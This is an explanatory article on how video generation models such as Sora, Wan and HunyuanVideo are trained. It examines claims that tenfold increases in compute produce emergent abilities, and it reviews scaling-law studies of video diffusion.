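# Scaling compute in video generation models and the capabilities nobody trained for

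## How video generation models are trained, and what counts as an emergent capability

A video generation model is a neural network that produces a short video from a text description, a still image, or both. Well-known examples include OpenAI's Sora, Google DeepMind's Veo and Alibaba's Wan. Developers train such a model mainly on one task, restoring videos that they have corrupted with noise. They report that large models can also do things nobody set as a goal, such as keeping an object in existence while it is hidden, making a missed basketball shot bounce off the backboard, and guiding a dot through a maze. Developers often credit these abilities to growth in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the report that introduced Sora, called them "purely phenomena of scale". Whether that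 is right depends partly on how the training works and partly on the meaning of "emergent", which researchers use in at least three ways.

### Learning video by removing noise

Diffusion transformers are now the dominant design for video generators, according to *WaveAlign* (2026), a paper on speeding up video generation. A transformer is a network that takes in a sequence of small units, called tokens, and lets each token draw on information from the others through a mechanism called attention. Language models use the same design, with pieces of words as tokens. Diffusion is a training method in which the network learns to remove noise that has been added to data. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) combined the two for still images, before the combination became dominant for video.

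The technical report *Wan* (2025) describes the training procedure in numerical detail. First, a separate network called the encoder compresses the raw video into a much smaller array of numbers called latents. It shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4 (the first frame shrinks only in space), and it keeps 16 numbers at each position where the video had three colour values. A five-second clip of 81 frames at 1280 × 720 pixels holds about 224 million colour values. Its latents fill a grid of 21 × 90 × 160 positions, which hold about 4.8 million numbers. A matching decoder turns latents back into pixels.

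The model then cuts the latents into spacetime patches, small blocks that each span a few pixels and a few frames. In Wan, one patch covers 16 × 16 pixels over four frames of the original video, so the example clip yields 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 patches. Each patch becomes one token for the transformer.

Then comes the noise. The training program picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the clip's latents, x₁, with random numbers of the same shape, x₀:

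xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 1 the mixture is the clean clip, and at t = 0 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a caption, and predicts the velocity, v = x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from the noise to the clip. Suppose one latent value is 0.8, the noise drawn for it is −0.4, and t is 0.25. The network receives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct output is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. The clean value can be recovered from the velocity, since −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8. Some developers have the network predict the clean signal directly, as OpenAI describes for Sora, or the noise, as Peebles and Xie did. Simple arithmetic converts each of these predictions into the others. The training loss is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over all values. Validation loss is the same average on videos the model has not seen.

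A network can't get from −0.1 to 1.2 using the first number alone, so it has to use the other patches and the caption. If neighbouring frames show a ball in flight, the ball's path helps the network predict what a noisy patch further along should contain. Learning to remove noise from images might therefore teach a network something about how objects move, and a network with more capacity or more training might learn more.

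To produce a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, typically about 50 times for Wan. Each run moves the latents a small step along the predicted velocity, and the decoder turns the final latents into pixels.

Text that accompanies videos on the web tends to be too sparse for training, so developers build a second model to write detailed captions, as OpenAI did for Sora. For *HunyuanVideo* (2024), an open model from Tencent, the captioning model describes the content, background, style, shot type, lighting and atmosphere of each clip, and a classifier adds labels for 14 types of camera movement. Users type short prompts, unlike these captions, so both systems include a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands the user's prompt before the video model receives it.

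Training also happens in stages. Wan and HunyuanVideo were both trained first on low-resolution still images, then on short, low-resolution clips mixed with images, and then at higher resolutions. HunyuanVideo's last stage used about a million samples that human annotators had picked for their appearance and motion. When a developer releases a new model trained with more compute, any of these aspects of training may have changed too.

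### All frames together or in order

In the standard design, the program removes noise from the whole clip at once, and every patch can attend to every other patch, including those from later frames. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this design bidirectional. Bill Peebles, co-inventor of the diffusion transformer and head of the Sora team, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that object permanence arises because each position has the context of the entire video. If a dog walks behind a tree, the patches where it comes out can exchange information with the patches where it went in. Peebles also called the design "a really powerful inductive bias for video", meaning that it steers the network towards suitable solutions. His statement is compatible with OpenAI's report, which had ruled out only built-in assumptions about things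 like objects and three-dimensional space. Together, though, the two suggest that compute works in combination with a well-chosen architecture.

An autoregressive model generates a clip in order, one frame or small group of frames at a time, with each group based on the ones before it. It splits the probability of the whole video into a product, p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, where each factor also depends on the caption. Language models generate text in the same way. A model can combine autoregression with diffusion by going through the frames in order and producing each group by removing noise. Generating frames in order suits interactive uses, such as a simulated world that responds to a player, because later frames depend on input the player hasn't given yet.

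The drawback is that errors build up when the model continues its own footage, because in training it usually continues real footage. Zheng and colleagues measured this with an automatic image-quality score. When their model continued real frames, the score stayed flat, at 0.824 in the first group of frames and 0.822 in the twentieth. When it continued its own output, the score fell to 0.592. On VBench, a benchmark for generated video, their plain autoregressive model scored 71.14, compared with 77.28 for a bidirectional model trained under the same setup, although changes to the training method closed nearly all of that gap.

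However, a model that produces better pictures does not necessarily keep better track of facts. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained autoregressive and bidirectional models from scratch to predict the turns of a Rubik's Cube. The best autoregressive models got far more of the cube's colours right than bidirectional models of the same size.

### Counting training compute

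The usual estimate of training compute comes from work on language models by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For every token that passes through the network, each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. That makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards, the "backward pass", costs about twice as much, which adds four. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

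C ≈ 6 × N × D

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because the numbers are huge, many use the PF-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The formula makes it easy to see how little the phrase "ten times the compute" specifies. Take a model with a billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, which is about 132,000 clips of the size in the example above. There are many ways to spend ten times as much:

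| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (0.7 PF-days) |
| Larger network | 10 billion | 10 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP (6.9 PF-days) |
| More data | 1 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP (6.9 PF-days) |
| Some of both | 2 billion | 50 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP (6.9 PF-days) |

A developer can train on more tokens without adding videos, by repeating the same clips, raising the resolution, or cutting the patches finer. Peebles and Xie point out that halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of tokens in an image and at least quadruples the compute, but hardly changes the number of parameters. There is no reason to assume that all these ways of adding tokens would produce the same abilities.

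The formula needs two corrections for video. One concerns sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks but use only some of them for each token. According to *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), this design lets total capacity grow while keeping the computation per token under control. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters. *MAGI-2 Preview*, Sand.ai's page for its model of the same name, lists 114 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active per token. Using 114 billion in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of 19. The gap is smaller in Wan 2.2, which has 27 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, according to the article *Mixture of Video Experts*.

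The other correction raises the estimate, because the formula leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the square of their number. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because their networks were wide (each token carried many numbers) and their texts were short. Their rule of thumb is that the width should exceed a twelfth of the number of tokens the model takes in at once. A clip of 75,600 tokens would require a width above 6,300, but HunyuanVideo's is 3,072. *WaveAlign* reports that attention, the step that compares tokens, takes 73% of generation time for clips of 76,000 tokens and 90% for 364,000 tokens, and the *Wan* report gives up to 95% of training time at a million tokens. For long, sharp video, 6ND is therefore a lower bound, and the true figure may be much higher.

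### Three meanings of "emergent"

In the loosest sense, an ability is emergent if it was not a training target. OpenAI uses the word in roughly this sense for Sora. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li et al., 2025) does the same for Google DeepMind's Veo 3, and reports that the model succeeded at many of 62 kinds of visual task without being explicitly trained for them. Such abilities can be called *untargeted*. This definition is broad because the training loss rewards only accurate noise removal, so almost any other ability qualifies, including those learned from thousands of close examples.

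In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard, defining an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (some 230 PF-days). For LaMDA, another language model, the jump came at about 10²³ FLOP. Wei and colleagues stress that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, because better data may lower it. Some critics hold that all-or-nothing scoring produces the jumps, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises.

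To gather evidence that an ability was unforeseeable, researchers have to test models of different sizes, trained in much the same way, on the same task. Comparing two successive commercial products is not enough, because the differences between them are unknown.

Finally, researchers call an ability emergent when it appears abruptly during a single training run, with the model's size fixed. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) tracked a diffusion model as it learned to draw simple coloured shapes. By the fourth pass through the data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but up to the tenth pass it still strongly favoured red, the most common colour in the training images. Then it rather suddenly became able to draw small blue triangles, a combination outside its training data. The proposed explanation is that a correct picture needs the right colour, shape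 and size together, so the probabilities of getting each one right multiply, and steady progress on each can look like a sudden jump in the overall result. If the model gets each right half the time, independently of the others, one picture in eight is fully correct. If each rises to 90%, the share is 73%.

A series of improvements can be mistaken for a sudden leap. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a model reproduces the geometry of the Rubik's Cube after 0.034 PF-days of training, and first gets all 12 visible stickers right at 0.57 PF-days, about 17 times as much. The cube's shape came before its colours, but a few snapshots of one example cannot show how sudden the change was. When an ability seems to appear also depends on how it is tested. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) proposes that image generators acquire some abilities suddenly but that plain prompts may fail to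 bring them out. The experimenters used other means, such as changing the network's internal activity or exaggerating the colour signal in the prompt. An ability that seems new may therefore have been acquired earlier, before ordinary prompts could bring it out.

A claim of emergence can be true in one of these senses and false in another. The small blue triangles were untargeted and appeared abruptly, but a single run can't show whether they could have been predicted from smaller models. The training videos of Guo and colleagues show correct stickers on the cube, so producing them is hardly untargeted, however late the ability appears. Maze solving might be untargeted and still improve so steadily with model size that it could have been predicted. Peebles says that object permanence begins to emerge past a "critical flops threshold", which could refer to larger models or longer training,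 because both use more flops.

### What the training data contained

It is nearly impossible for an outsider to check that the best-known models were not trained for a capability, because their developers keep the training data secret. OpenAI's Sora report omits the details of the model and its implementation, and Peebles has said only that the team spent a lot of time on the best mix of data for a world simulator, a model that predicts how an environment changes. The training data can stay secret even when the weights are public. Anyone can download Wan 2.2, but *Mixture of Video Experts* lists the model's training data among the things that Alibaba has not disclosed.

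The web holds footage of nearly everything that researchers like to test. Wiedemer and colleagues found a likely example when they tested Veo 3 on a version of segmentation, a standard vision task, by asking it to cover each object in a picture with a flat colour while the background faded to green or white. The overlap with the correct outlines was 0.74 with a green background and 0.66 with a white one. They suggest that the common use of green screens may explain the difference, though green may simply stand out better against pale objects. If they are right, the model had seen a great many videos of people cleanly separated from a plain green background, which is very close to segmentation, even though nobody had set that as a training task.

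OpenAI reports that Sora can imitate the video game Minecraft when a prompt mentions "Minecraft". People have uploaded enormous amounts of Minecraft footage, as well as videos of mazes and other puzzles being solved by hand. A model trained on such clips may have learned a general method, or it may reproduce the look of a solution, and a few successful examples don't show which.

Captions also make it harder to tell emergent capabilities from trained ones. HunyuanVideo's captions label camera movements, so the model learns "pan left" from labeled examples. Wan's developers taught their captioning model to count objects and describe spatial relations such as left and right, and this knowledge can reach the video model through the captions. An apparent capability may also come from the prompt rewriter. Veo 3 solved simple Sudoku puzzles, but Wiedemer and colleagues think the solution probably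 came from the language model that rewrites the prompts.

"Not trained for" can mean that the developers set no separate objective for the task, that no caption described it explicitly, or that the training data contained no footage of it. Developers can usually say that they set no separate objective, but outsiders can rarely verify that the data contained no such footage.

Experiments with artificial data avoid the problem, because the researchers make every training video themselves. For each clip, Guo and colleagues drew nine random moves from 18 possible ones, never turning the same face twice in a row, which allows 18 × 15⁸, or about 46 billion, sequences. Even their longest training runs used only 8 million videos, so a test sequence has a less than one in 5,000 chance of having appeared in training. Copying a remembered clip therefore cannot explain success on such a test. The drawback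 is that the videos show only one cube from one fixed camera, so the results may not hold for a model trained on video from the web.

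## OpenAI's Sora and the claim about tenfold compute

The claim that video models gain new abilities from compute alone goes back to the report OpenAI published with the first Sora on 15 February 2024. The model could generate up to a minute of high-definition video, and most of the report is a gallery of its clips with short comments. The gallery compares samples from different amounts of training compute and shows examples of four "emergent" abilities that OpenAI attributed to scale. Bill Peebles made a broader claim in November 2025, when he said the models' results amazed him each time his team increased compute tenfold.

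### Samples at three levels of compute

The comparison shows clips at a base level of training compute, at 4 times that level and at 32 times. OpenAI used the same prompt and the same seed, the number that determines the random noise from which a clip starts, for every clip, so the differences between them should come from the training. OpenAI concluded that "sample quality improves markedly as training compute increases".

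The clips are better evidence of the effect of compute than a comparison of two commercial products. But OpenAI wrote that they show samples "as training progresses", which suggests they came from one network at different points in its training. If so, the number of parameters never changed, and the 32-fold increase (about one and a half tenfold steps, since 10¹·⁵ ≈ 32) came entirely from more training tokens. In that case, the clips can't show what a larger network would have done.

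Snapshots can also make extra compute look more valuable than it is. Training programs usually make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, which improves the results, and an early snapshot misses that phase. A model OpenAI had planned for the base budget from the start would probably have produced a better clip than the base one.

The bigger problem is that the comparison shows only general picture quality. It doesn't show, for example, a dog that vanishes behind a tree at base compute but reappears at 32×. The report illustrates the four abilities only with clips from Sora itself, so a reader can't see whether they were missing at lower compute. Better picture quality is weak evidence for these abilities. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) tested Sora and five other generators on fluids, optics, solid objects,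 magnetism and heat. They found that the models' understanding of physics was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

### The four abilities and the admitted failures

OpenAI called the first ability 3D consistency. When the camera moves and rotates, people and objects keep their proper places in three-dimensional space. OpenAI gave no measurement of this, though it is fairly easy to measure. Software can try to build a single three-dimensional model from the frames, which works poorly if the geometry is inconsistent.

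OpenAI also said that Sora "often, though not always" showed long-range coherence and object permanence. People, animals and objects could persist while they were hidden or outside the frame, and a character could keep the same appearance across several shots.

Sora could also sometimes show actions that leave lasting changes. A painter's new strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who bit into a burger left bite marks.

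The last ability was simulating Minecraft. Sora generated video of the game, rendering the world and controlling the player with what OpenAI called "a basic policy", meaning a simple way of choosing actions. No human was playing, but the ability was easy to misread. *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator*, published the next day by the technology news site The Decoder, described it under a heading about interactive 3D worlds.

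OpenAI acknowledged that Sora did not accurately model the physics of many basic interactions, such as glass shattering. Objects also appeared out of nowhere, and long clips became incoherent. Eating did not always change the food correctly, so OpenAI listed it as both an ability and a failure. Presumably Sora got the bite marks right in some clips and wrong in others, but OpenAI's "sometimes" could mean 5% of the time or 60%.

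A gallery can't settle this, because OpenAI didn't explain how it chose the clips. Suppose a model preserves a hidden object in only 5% of its clips. Generating 50 clips still gives a 92% chance of at least one good example (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). If another model succeeds half the time, five clips give a 97% chance. The published examples from the two models might look equally good, although one model is ten times as reliable as the other. There is no evidence that OpenAI searched through large numbers of clips, but without a success rate, the examples show only that Sora could do these things at least once.

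### Explanations other than compute

OpenAI's description of the abilities as "purely phenomena of scale" does not rule out that the training data contributed. According to The Decoder, Jim Fan of Nvidia and others suspected that OpenAI had trained Sora partly on scenes from Unreal Engine 5, a program for making video games. As evidence, the article cited dust that rose only behind a car and not around it, movements too uniform for real people, and the 3D consistency itself.

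If the suspicion is right, OpenAI could have generated as many geometrically perfect training scenes for Sora as it wanted, with any camera movement. But the evidence is weak. Ordinary camera footage is also consistent in three dimensions, so 3D consistency does little to distinguish it from game-engine footage, and the odd-looking dust could be a mistake by the model. OpenAI did not comment on the training data at the time. For the later Sora 2, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists public internet material, material from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". That list neither confirms nor rules out footage from a game engine.

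The 2024 report contains evidence that Sora's improvement did not come from compute alone. OpenAI compared Sora with a version trained on videos cropped to squares, a common practice at the time. That version sometimes generated videos with the subject partly out of view, while Sora, which learned from videos in their original shapes, framed its subjects better. OpenAI also found that highly descriptive captions improved both the videos' overall quality and their match with the text. Neither change concerns the four abilities directly, but both show that OpenAI was improving the data while it was increasing the compute. A model that learns from detailed captions about what each object is doing may well keep better track of objects.

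### Sora 2 and the missed basketball shot

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Its announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), claimed that the model could do things that were very difficult, and in some cases impossible, for earlier video models. The examples were Olympic gymnastics routines, a backflip on a paddleboard with realistic buoyancy, and a figure skater performing a triple axel with a cat on her head.

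The most interesting example is how Sora 2 handles a missed basketball shot. OpenAI wrote that earlier models were "overoptimistic" and distorted reality to give users what they had asked for, so the ball might jump to the hoop even after a miss. In Sora 2 it bounces off the backboard. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Peebles described this as the difference between a failure of the model and a failure of the agent, meaning the simulated person. When the ball bounces off the backboard, the player has missed but the simulation has worked. Peebles gave no success rate beyond saying that Sora 2 follows the laws of physics "most of the time".

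The distinction is useful, but it makes scoring harder. If a user asks for a perfect landing and the gymnast falls over, the model may be realistically simulating a fall, or it may be unable to produce a landing. A fair test needs one score for whether the motion is physically possible and another for whether the video matches the prompt. A model that generated only realistic failures could do very well on the first score alone.

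More compute is one possible reason for the change in the ball's behaviour, but there are cheaper ones. Most diffusion models use a technique called guidance when they generate a clip. The program runs the network once with the caption and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

v = v(no caption) + w × [v(caption) − v(no caption)]

With w = 1, the model uses its ordinary prediction with the caption. Larger values push the clip harder towards the caption, and if most captions about shooting a basketball come from clips of successful shots, this may pull the ball towards the hoop. Lowering w might make misses more common without any further training. Captions that say clearly whether each shot went in might also make misses more common, and the prompt rewriter could do so by adding the miss and the rebound to the prompt. None of this is known to have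 happened with Sora 2, but the example can't be credited to compute until someone has ruled out these explanations.

OpenAI also wrote that Sora 2 was "far from perfect" and made plenty of mistakes, but called the model "validation" that further scaling of neural networks on video would bring them closer to simulating reality. The announcement contains no compute figures or measurements of physical accuracy.

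The Sora 2 system card includes test results for safety but not for physics, where it offers only the general statement that Sora 2 is more accurate than earlier models. To evaluate the safety filters, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts, generated videos from them with an unrestricted version of the model, graded the results and turned them into an automated test. The filters caught between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe content, depending on the category. OpenAI could have built a similar test for hidden objects or bouncing balls.

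### What Peebles said about compute

Sequoia Capital published its interview with the Sora 2 team on 6 November 2025, about five weeks after the launch. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, asked whether a model needs a body in the physical world to become a simulator good enough for science. Peebles replied that some physical agency would probably help, but that he was always amazed at what "just magically falls out" with another 10× of compute. He added that this happened with "very limited changes" in the training data and the fundamental approach.

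Those last words make the claim much stronger than "our new model is better", because they mean that OpenAI had come close to changing one thing at a time. "Every time" implies that it had done so more than once. Peebles did not say how many tenfold steps there had been or which abilities had appeared at which step, so an outsider learns little except that the head of the team was repeatedly surprised. His remark is still some evidence, because he had seen the unreleased models, though he also had a product to promote.

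Earlier in the same interview, Huang had asked whether Sora 2 was "purely a function of scaling". Peebles answered that since the first Sora, the team had spent a long time on "core generative modeling research" to find the next big improvement. He then described the missed shot, which he also credited to the research. Huang took this to mean that scale was not the only cause. Peebles then said that the simulated agents were "mostly implicit from scale", just as object permanence had begun to appear in Sora 1 past a "critical flops threshold". He added that at higher compute, models respect the laws of physics in a way they don't at lower compute.

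He gave two explanations for much the same behaviour within a few sentences. Both can be true. Better methods may let a model learn more from each unit of compute, and OpenAI may also have used more compute. Perhaps the remark about tenfold steps refers to internal training runs in which the method hardly changed, while the difference between Sora 1 and Sora 2 also reflects a year and a half of research. If so, OpenAI has good evidence for the claim but hasn't published it.

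Peebles also gave no number for the threshold and didn't define success. A sharp threshold would be hard to tell apart from gradual improvement in casual use. For example, the share of clips with correct object permanence might rise from 2% to 10%, 35% and 70% over three tenfold increases in compute. Someone who watched a handful of clips at each level would probably see no correct ones at first, then perhaps one, and then enough that the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly.

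Peebles also said he didn't know whether simplified pictures of the world, such as sketches, help a model learn physical concepts more efficiently, and he thought this was an important scientific question. If they do, two models trained with equal compute but different shares of such pictures could differ in how well they learn physics.

### The comparison with GPT-1 and GPT-3.5

OpenAI's researchers often explained their expectations by comparing video models to language models. In a 2024 talk at AGI House, a venue for AI developers in California, Peebles and his colleague Tim Brooks called Sora "the GPT-1 of video", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video"*. GPT-1, released in 2018, was the first of OpenAI's GPT language models. It interested mainly researchers, but its much larger successors could do far more. Brooks and Peebles expected larger video models to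 improve in the same way at handling complex physical processes, causality, and reasoning about space and time.

In the Sora 2 announcement, OpenAI repeated the comparison with GPT-1 and wrote that Sora 2 might be the "GPT-3.5 moment for video", referring to the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Peebles told Sequoia Capital that the GPT-3.5 comparison was about usability, since Sora 2 was the first version that large numbers of people wanted to use. He thought scientific uses would need another breakthrough, comparable to GPT-4.

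The analogy only partly supports the claim about compute. GPT-3.5 was far larger than GPT-1, but OpenAI had also trained it on human judgements of its answers, which did much to make it useful. The Sora 2 announcement likewise says that developers of video models still have to master post-training, the further training that follows the main run. If OpenAI's description of Sora 2 is accurate, physical interactions did improve, and the 2024 talk's predictions hold up reasonably well. But Brooks and Peebles named only broad areas of improvement and gave no amounts of compute, so almost any progress would have fitted their forecast.

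### What would make the claim checkable

To test the claim about tenfold compute, OpenAI would need to compare at least three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. The models would need the same data mix, captions and basic design, and the same settings for generating clips, including guidance and the prompt rewriter. OpenAI would also have to say how it divided each increase in compute between parameters and training tokens. Absolute figures in FLOP would help other researchers, but OpenAI could keep them secret and publish only the ratios, as it did in 2024.

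The abilities also need definitions. For object permanence, a tester could give each model the opening frames of a red car about to pass behind a billboard, and count a success if one red car, and no other car, comes out on the far side at about the right time. Sora accepted images and videos as prompts, so this test was feasible. The tester should fix the scenes and the scoring rule before generating anything, use several seeds per scene and publish every clip. If a model succeeds about half the time, 20 clips give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, and 200 clips give about 7.

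To test for a threshold, OpenAI would need more closely spaced levels of compute and a graded score alongside the pass-or-fail one, such as how far the returning car is from where it should be. If the graded score improves steadily while the pass rate jumps, much of the jump comes from the scoring rule. If both jump at the same level of compute, the case for a real threshold is much stronger.

Separating compute from research requires a different comparison. The table shows invented success rates for the missed-shot test:

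| | Compute of Sora 1 | Compute of Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of Sora 1 | 10% | 30% |
| Methods of Sora 2 | 40% | 80% |

In this example the success rate rises by 70 percentage points between the two products. More compute alone adds 20 points, better methods alone add 30, and combining them adds another 20. The public has seen clips only from the top-left and bottom-right cells, and based on those clips, either cause could account for all 70 points.

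Training a full-size model with outdated methods would be expensive, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to do it. Smaller models would be cheaper and could still answer part of the question. Researchers at ByteDance ran such experiments on simple physical laws, using artificial videos and models of several sizes.

### The dispute over "world simulator"

OpenAI used the phrase "world simulators" in the title of its 2024 report, but the text is more cautious. OpenAI wrote that Sora can simulate "some aspects" of people, animals and environments, and that scaling is a promising path towards general-purpose simulators. It became more confident about scaling over the course of the report, writing in the opening summary that its results "suggest" this and in the closing discussion that Sora's abilities "demonstrate" it.

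Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it wasteful to predict the world by generating pixels and said the approach was doomed to fail, according to The Decoder. Text consists of a limited set of symbols, so a language model can assign a probability to each possible next token. But a video can continue in countless slightly different ways, down to the movement of every leaf, and LeCun considers that uncertainty too hard to handle. His own model, V-JEPA, came out at almost the same time as Sora and predicts what happens in a video at a more abstract level, without generating pixels.

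Sora 2 counts against the prediction of failure, at least if success means convincing video. A diffusion model's starting noise leads it to one possible future, and a different seed leads to another, so the model doesn't have to describe them all. The charge that the method is wasteful has held up better, and Peebles partly agreed with it. He told Sequoia Capital that video contains much less intelligence per bit than text and is the most compute-intensive kind of data to work with, but he argued that there is so much video that it still contains more intelligence in total. He also accepted that video is a poor way to learn about things nobody can film, such as quantum mechanics. LeCun's objection is compatible with the claim about tenfold compute, since a wasteful method can still bring new abilities at each step.

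A research paper that The Decoder covered in 2026 sets stricter conditions for a world model. Such a model must be grounded in perception, interact with its environment and have a long-term memory. The researchers accept that video generators show some grasp of physical relationships, but they do not count Sora as a world model.

The dispute over whether Sora is a world simulator is partly about definitions, but Sora's design also imposes a practical limit. Sora takes a prompt and returns a finished clip, and users can't intervene partway through. Training the same design with a hundred times the compute might improve its physics and lengthen its memory, but it would not let a user open a door in the middle of a scene. Interaction needs a different design, such as an autoregressive one, so scaling alone could never have made Sora a world simulator by any definition that requires interaction.

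### Sora since 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The product was using a lot of compute while the company was short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI said that its research team would keep working on world simulation, with robotics as the aim. The app and website closed on 26 April. Developer access was to end on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

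The closure makes the claims about Sora harder to check. While Sora 2 was available, outside researchers could test the finished model on reasoning puzzles and written questions, but they could never test smaller or less-trained versions. With developer access gone, they can't run new tests on the finished model either.

In September 2026, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Sora's former head was starting a company with Katzenberg, a film producer, and that the company planned to train its own video models. A month later, *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, also in The Information, reported that OpenAI intended to bring Sora back.

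At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers assumed that the best way to make progress in robotics was to build on video models such as Sora, the company told Shao (2026) in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*. By November it had found that its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly, and it moved the robotics researchers to other teams. The change is evidence about how useful video models are for robots, but it doesn't show whether more compute gives these models new abilities. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, with a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in the most recent quarter, so it may have dropped Sora while its researchers were still seeing gains from scale.

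## Scaling laws for video models: what extra compute predictably buys

OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to calculate how much a tenfold increase in compute improved Sora. Several other groups have published such figures for their own video models, but only for validation loss (a model's average error on videos it has not seen), not abilities. The loss falls so regularly with compute that these groups could predict it for models they had not yet trained, usually to within a few per cent.

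### The formula and a worked example

The regularity takes the form of a power law with a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and L(C) is the lowest validation loss that a given design and dataset can reach with it. The floor, L∞, is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A diffusion model always has a floor because many different clips can produce the same noisy mixture, and the best the network can do is predict an average over them. The reducible loss is the gap between L(C) and the floor. The constant a sets the size of that gap and depends on the unit of compute, while the exponent b sets how quickly the gap shrinks as compute grows.

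Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, so 89% of it is left, whatever the values of a and C. If the floor is 0.50 and the loss is now 0.60, the next tenfold increase brings the loss down to 0.589, and two more bring it to 0.571. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million times the compute. A somewhat larger exponent changes the picture completely:

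| Exponent b | Reducible loss left after 10× compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | about 1,000,000× |
| 0.10 | 79% | about 1,000× |
| 0.15 | 71% | about 100× |

Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line, log(L − L∞) = log a − b·log C. Researchers therefore train a series of small models, fit a line to their results and extend it. The slope varies across experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, regards the law as a local description, not a universal theorem.

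### The first fits for video

OpenAI had fitted such a law to video more than three years before Sora. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained autoregressive transformers on about 100 hours of web video, cut into sequences of 16 frames and shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. With compute in PF-days, their fit was

L(C) = 0.95 + (C / 0.000022)^(−0.14)

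The formula gives a loss of 1.17 at 1 PF-day and 1.11 at 10 PF-days. The reducible loss falls by 28%, but the total loss falls by only 5% because most of it is irreducible.

For language, the exponent was 0.048, close to the one in the worked example. The two are not quite comparable, because the language data gave no usable estimate of a floor, so the fit left it out. For images, the exponent fell from 0.19 at 8 × 8 pixels to 0.10 at 32 × 32, so there is little reason to expect the exponent for tiny video clips to hold in high definition.

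Tencent's developers used scaling laws to decide how large to make *HunyuanVideo*. They trained seven image models with 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, and found the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute, C. The best size grew as C^0.56 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.43. When they continued training on video, starting from the best image checkpoints, the best size grew as C^0.36 and the number of tokens as C^0.63. Perhaps a model already trained on images benefits more from extra video data than from extra parameters. Tencent settled on 13 billion parameters, after also weighing the cost of running the finished model. The fits cover only the first, low-resolution stage of image training and of video training, and Tencent left the later stages to future work.

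### Yin and colleagues: the loss of a larger run, predicted

*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) is the most careful early study of scaling in video diffusion. Yin, Zhao and colleagues, from two Chinese universities and Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling, fitted scaling laws to four small models with 17, 57, 130 and 260 million parameters. They trained the models on 2 to 12 billion tokens, using clips of 17 frames at 256 × 256 pixels. To find the best model size, they used five compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the largest of which is only 0.07 PF-days.

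Their main finding was that two training settings can spoil a scaling law. The learning rate is how far each adjustment moves the network's parameters. The batch size is how much data the program averages over before making an adjustment. Larger batches give a less noisy direction, but they leave fewer adjustments for the same amount of data. Video models turned out to be more sensitive to both settings than language models, and the best values shift with model size N and training tokens T:

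best batch size ∝ T^0.81 × N^0.19

best learning rate ∝ T^(−0.05) × N^(−0.16)

Training on ten times as many tokens calls for a batch about 6.4 times as large, and a model with ten times as many parameters needs a learning rate about 31% lower. A developer who scales up without adjusting these settings will get a worse model than the same compute could have produced, and may wrongly conclude that scaling has stopped working.

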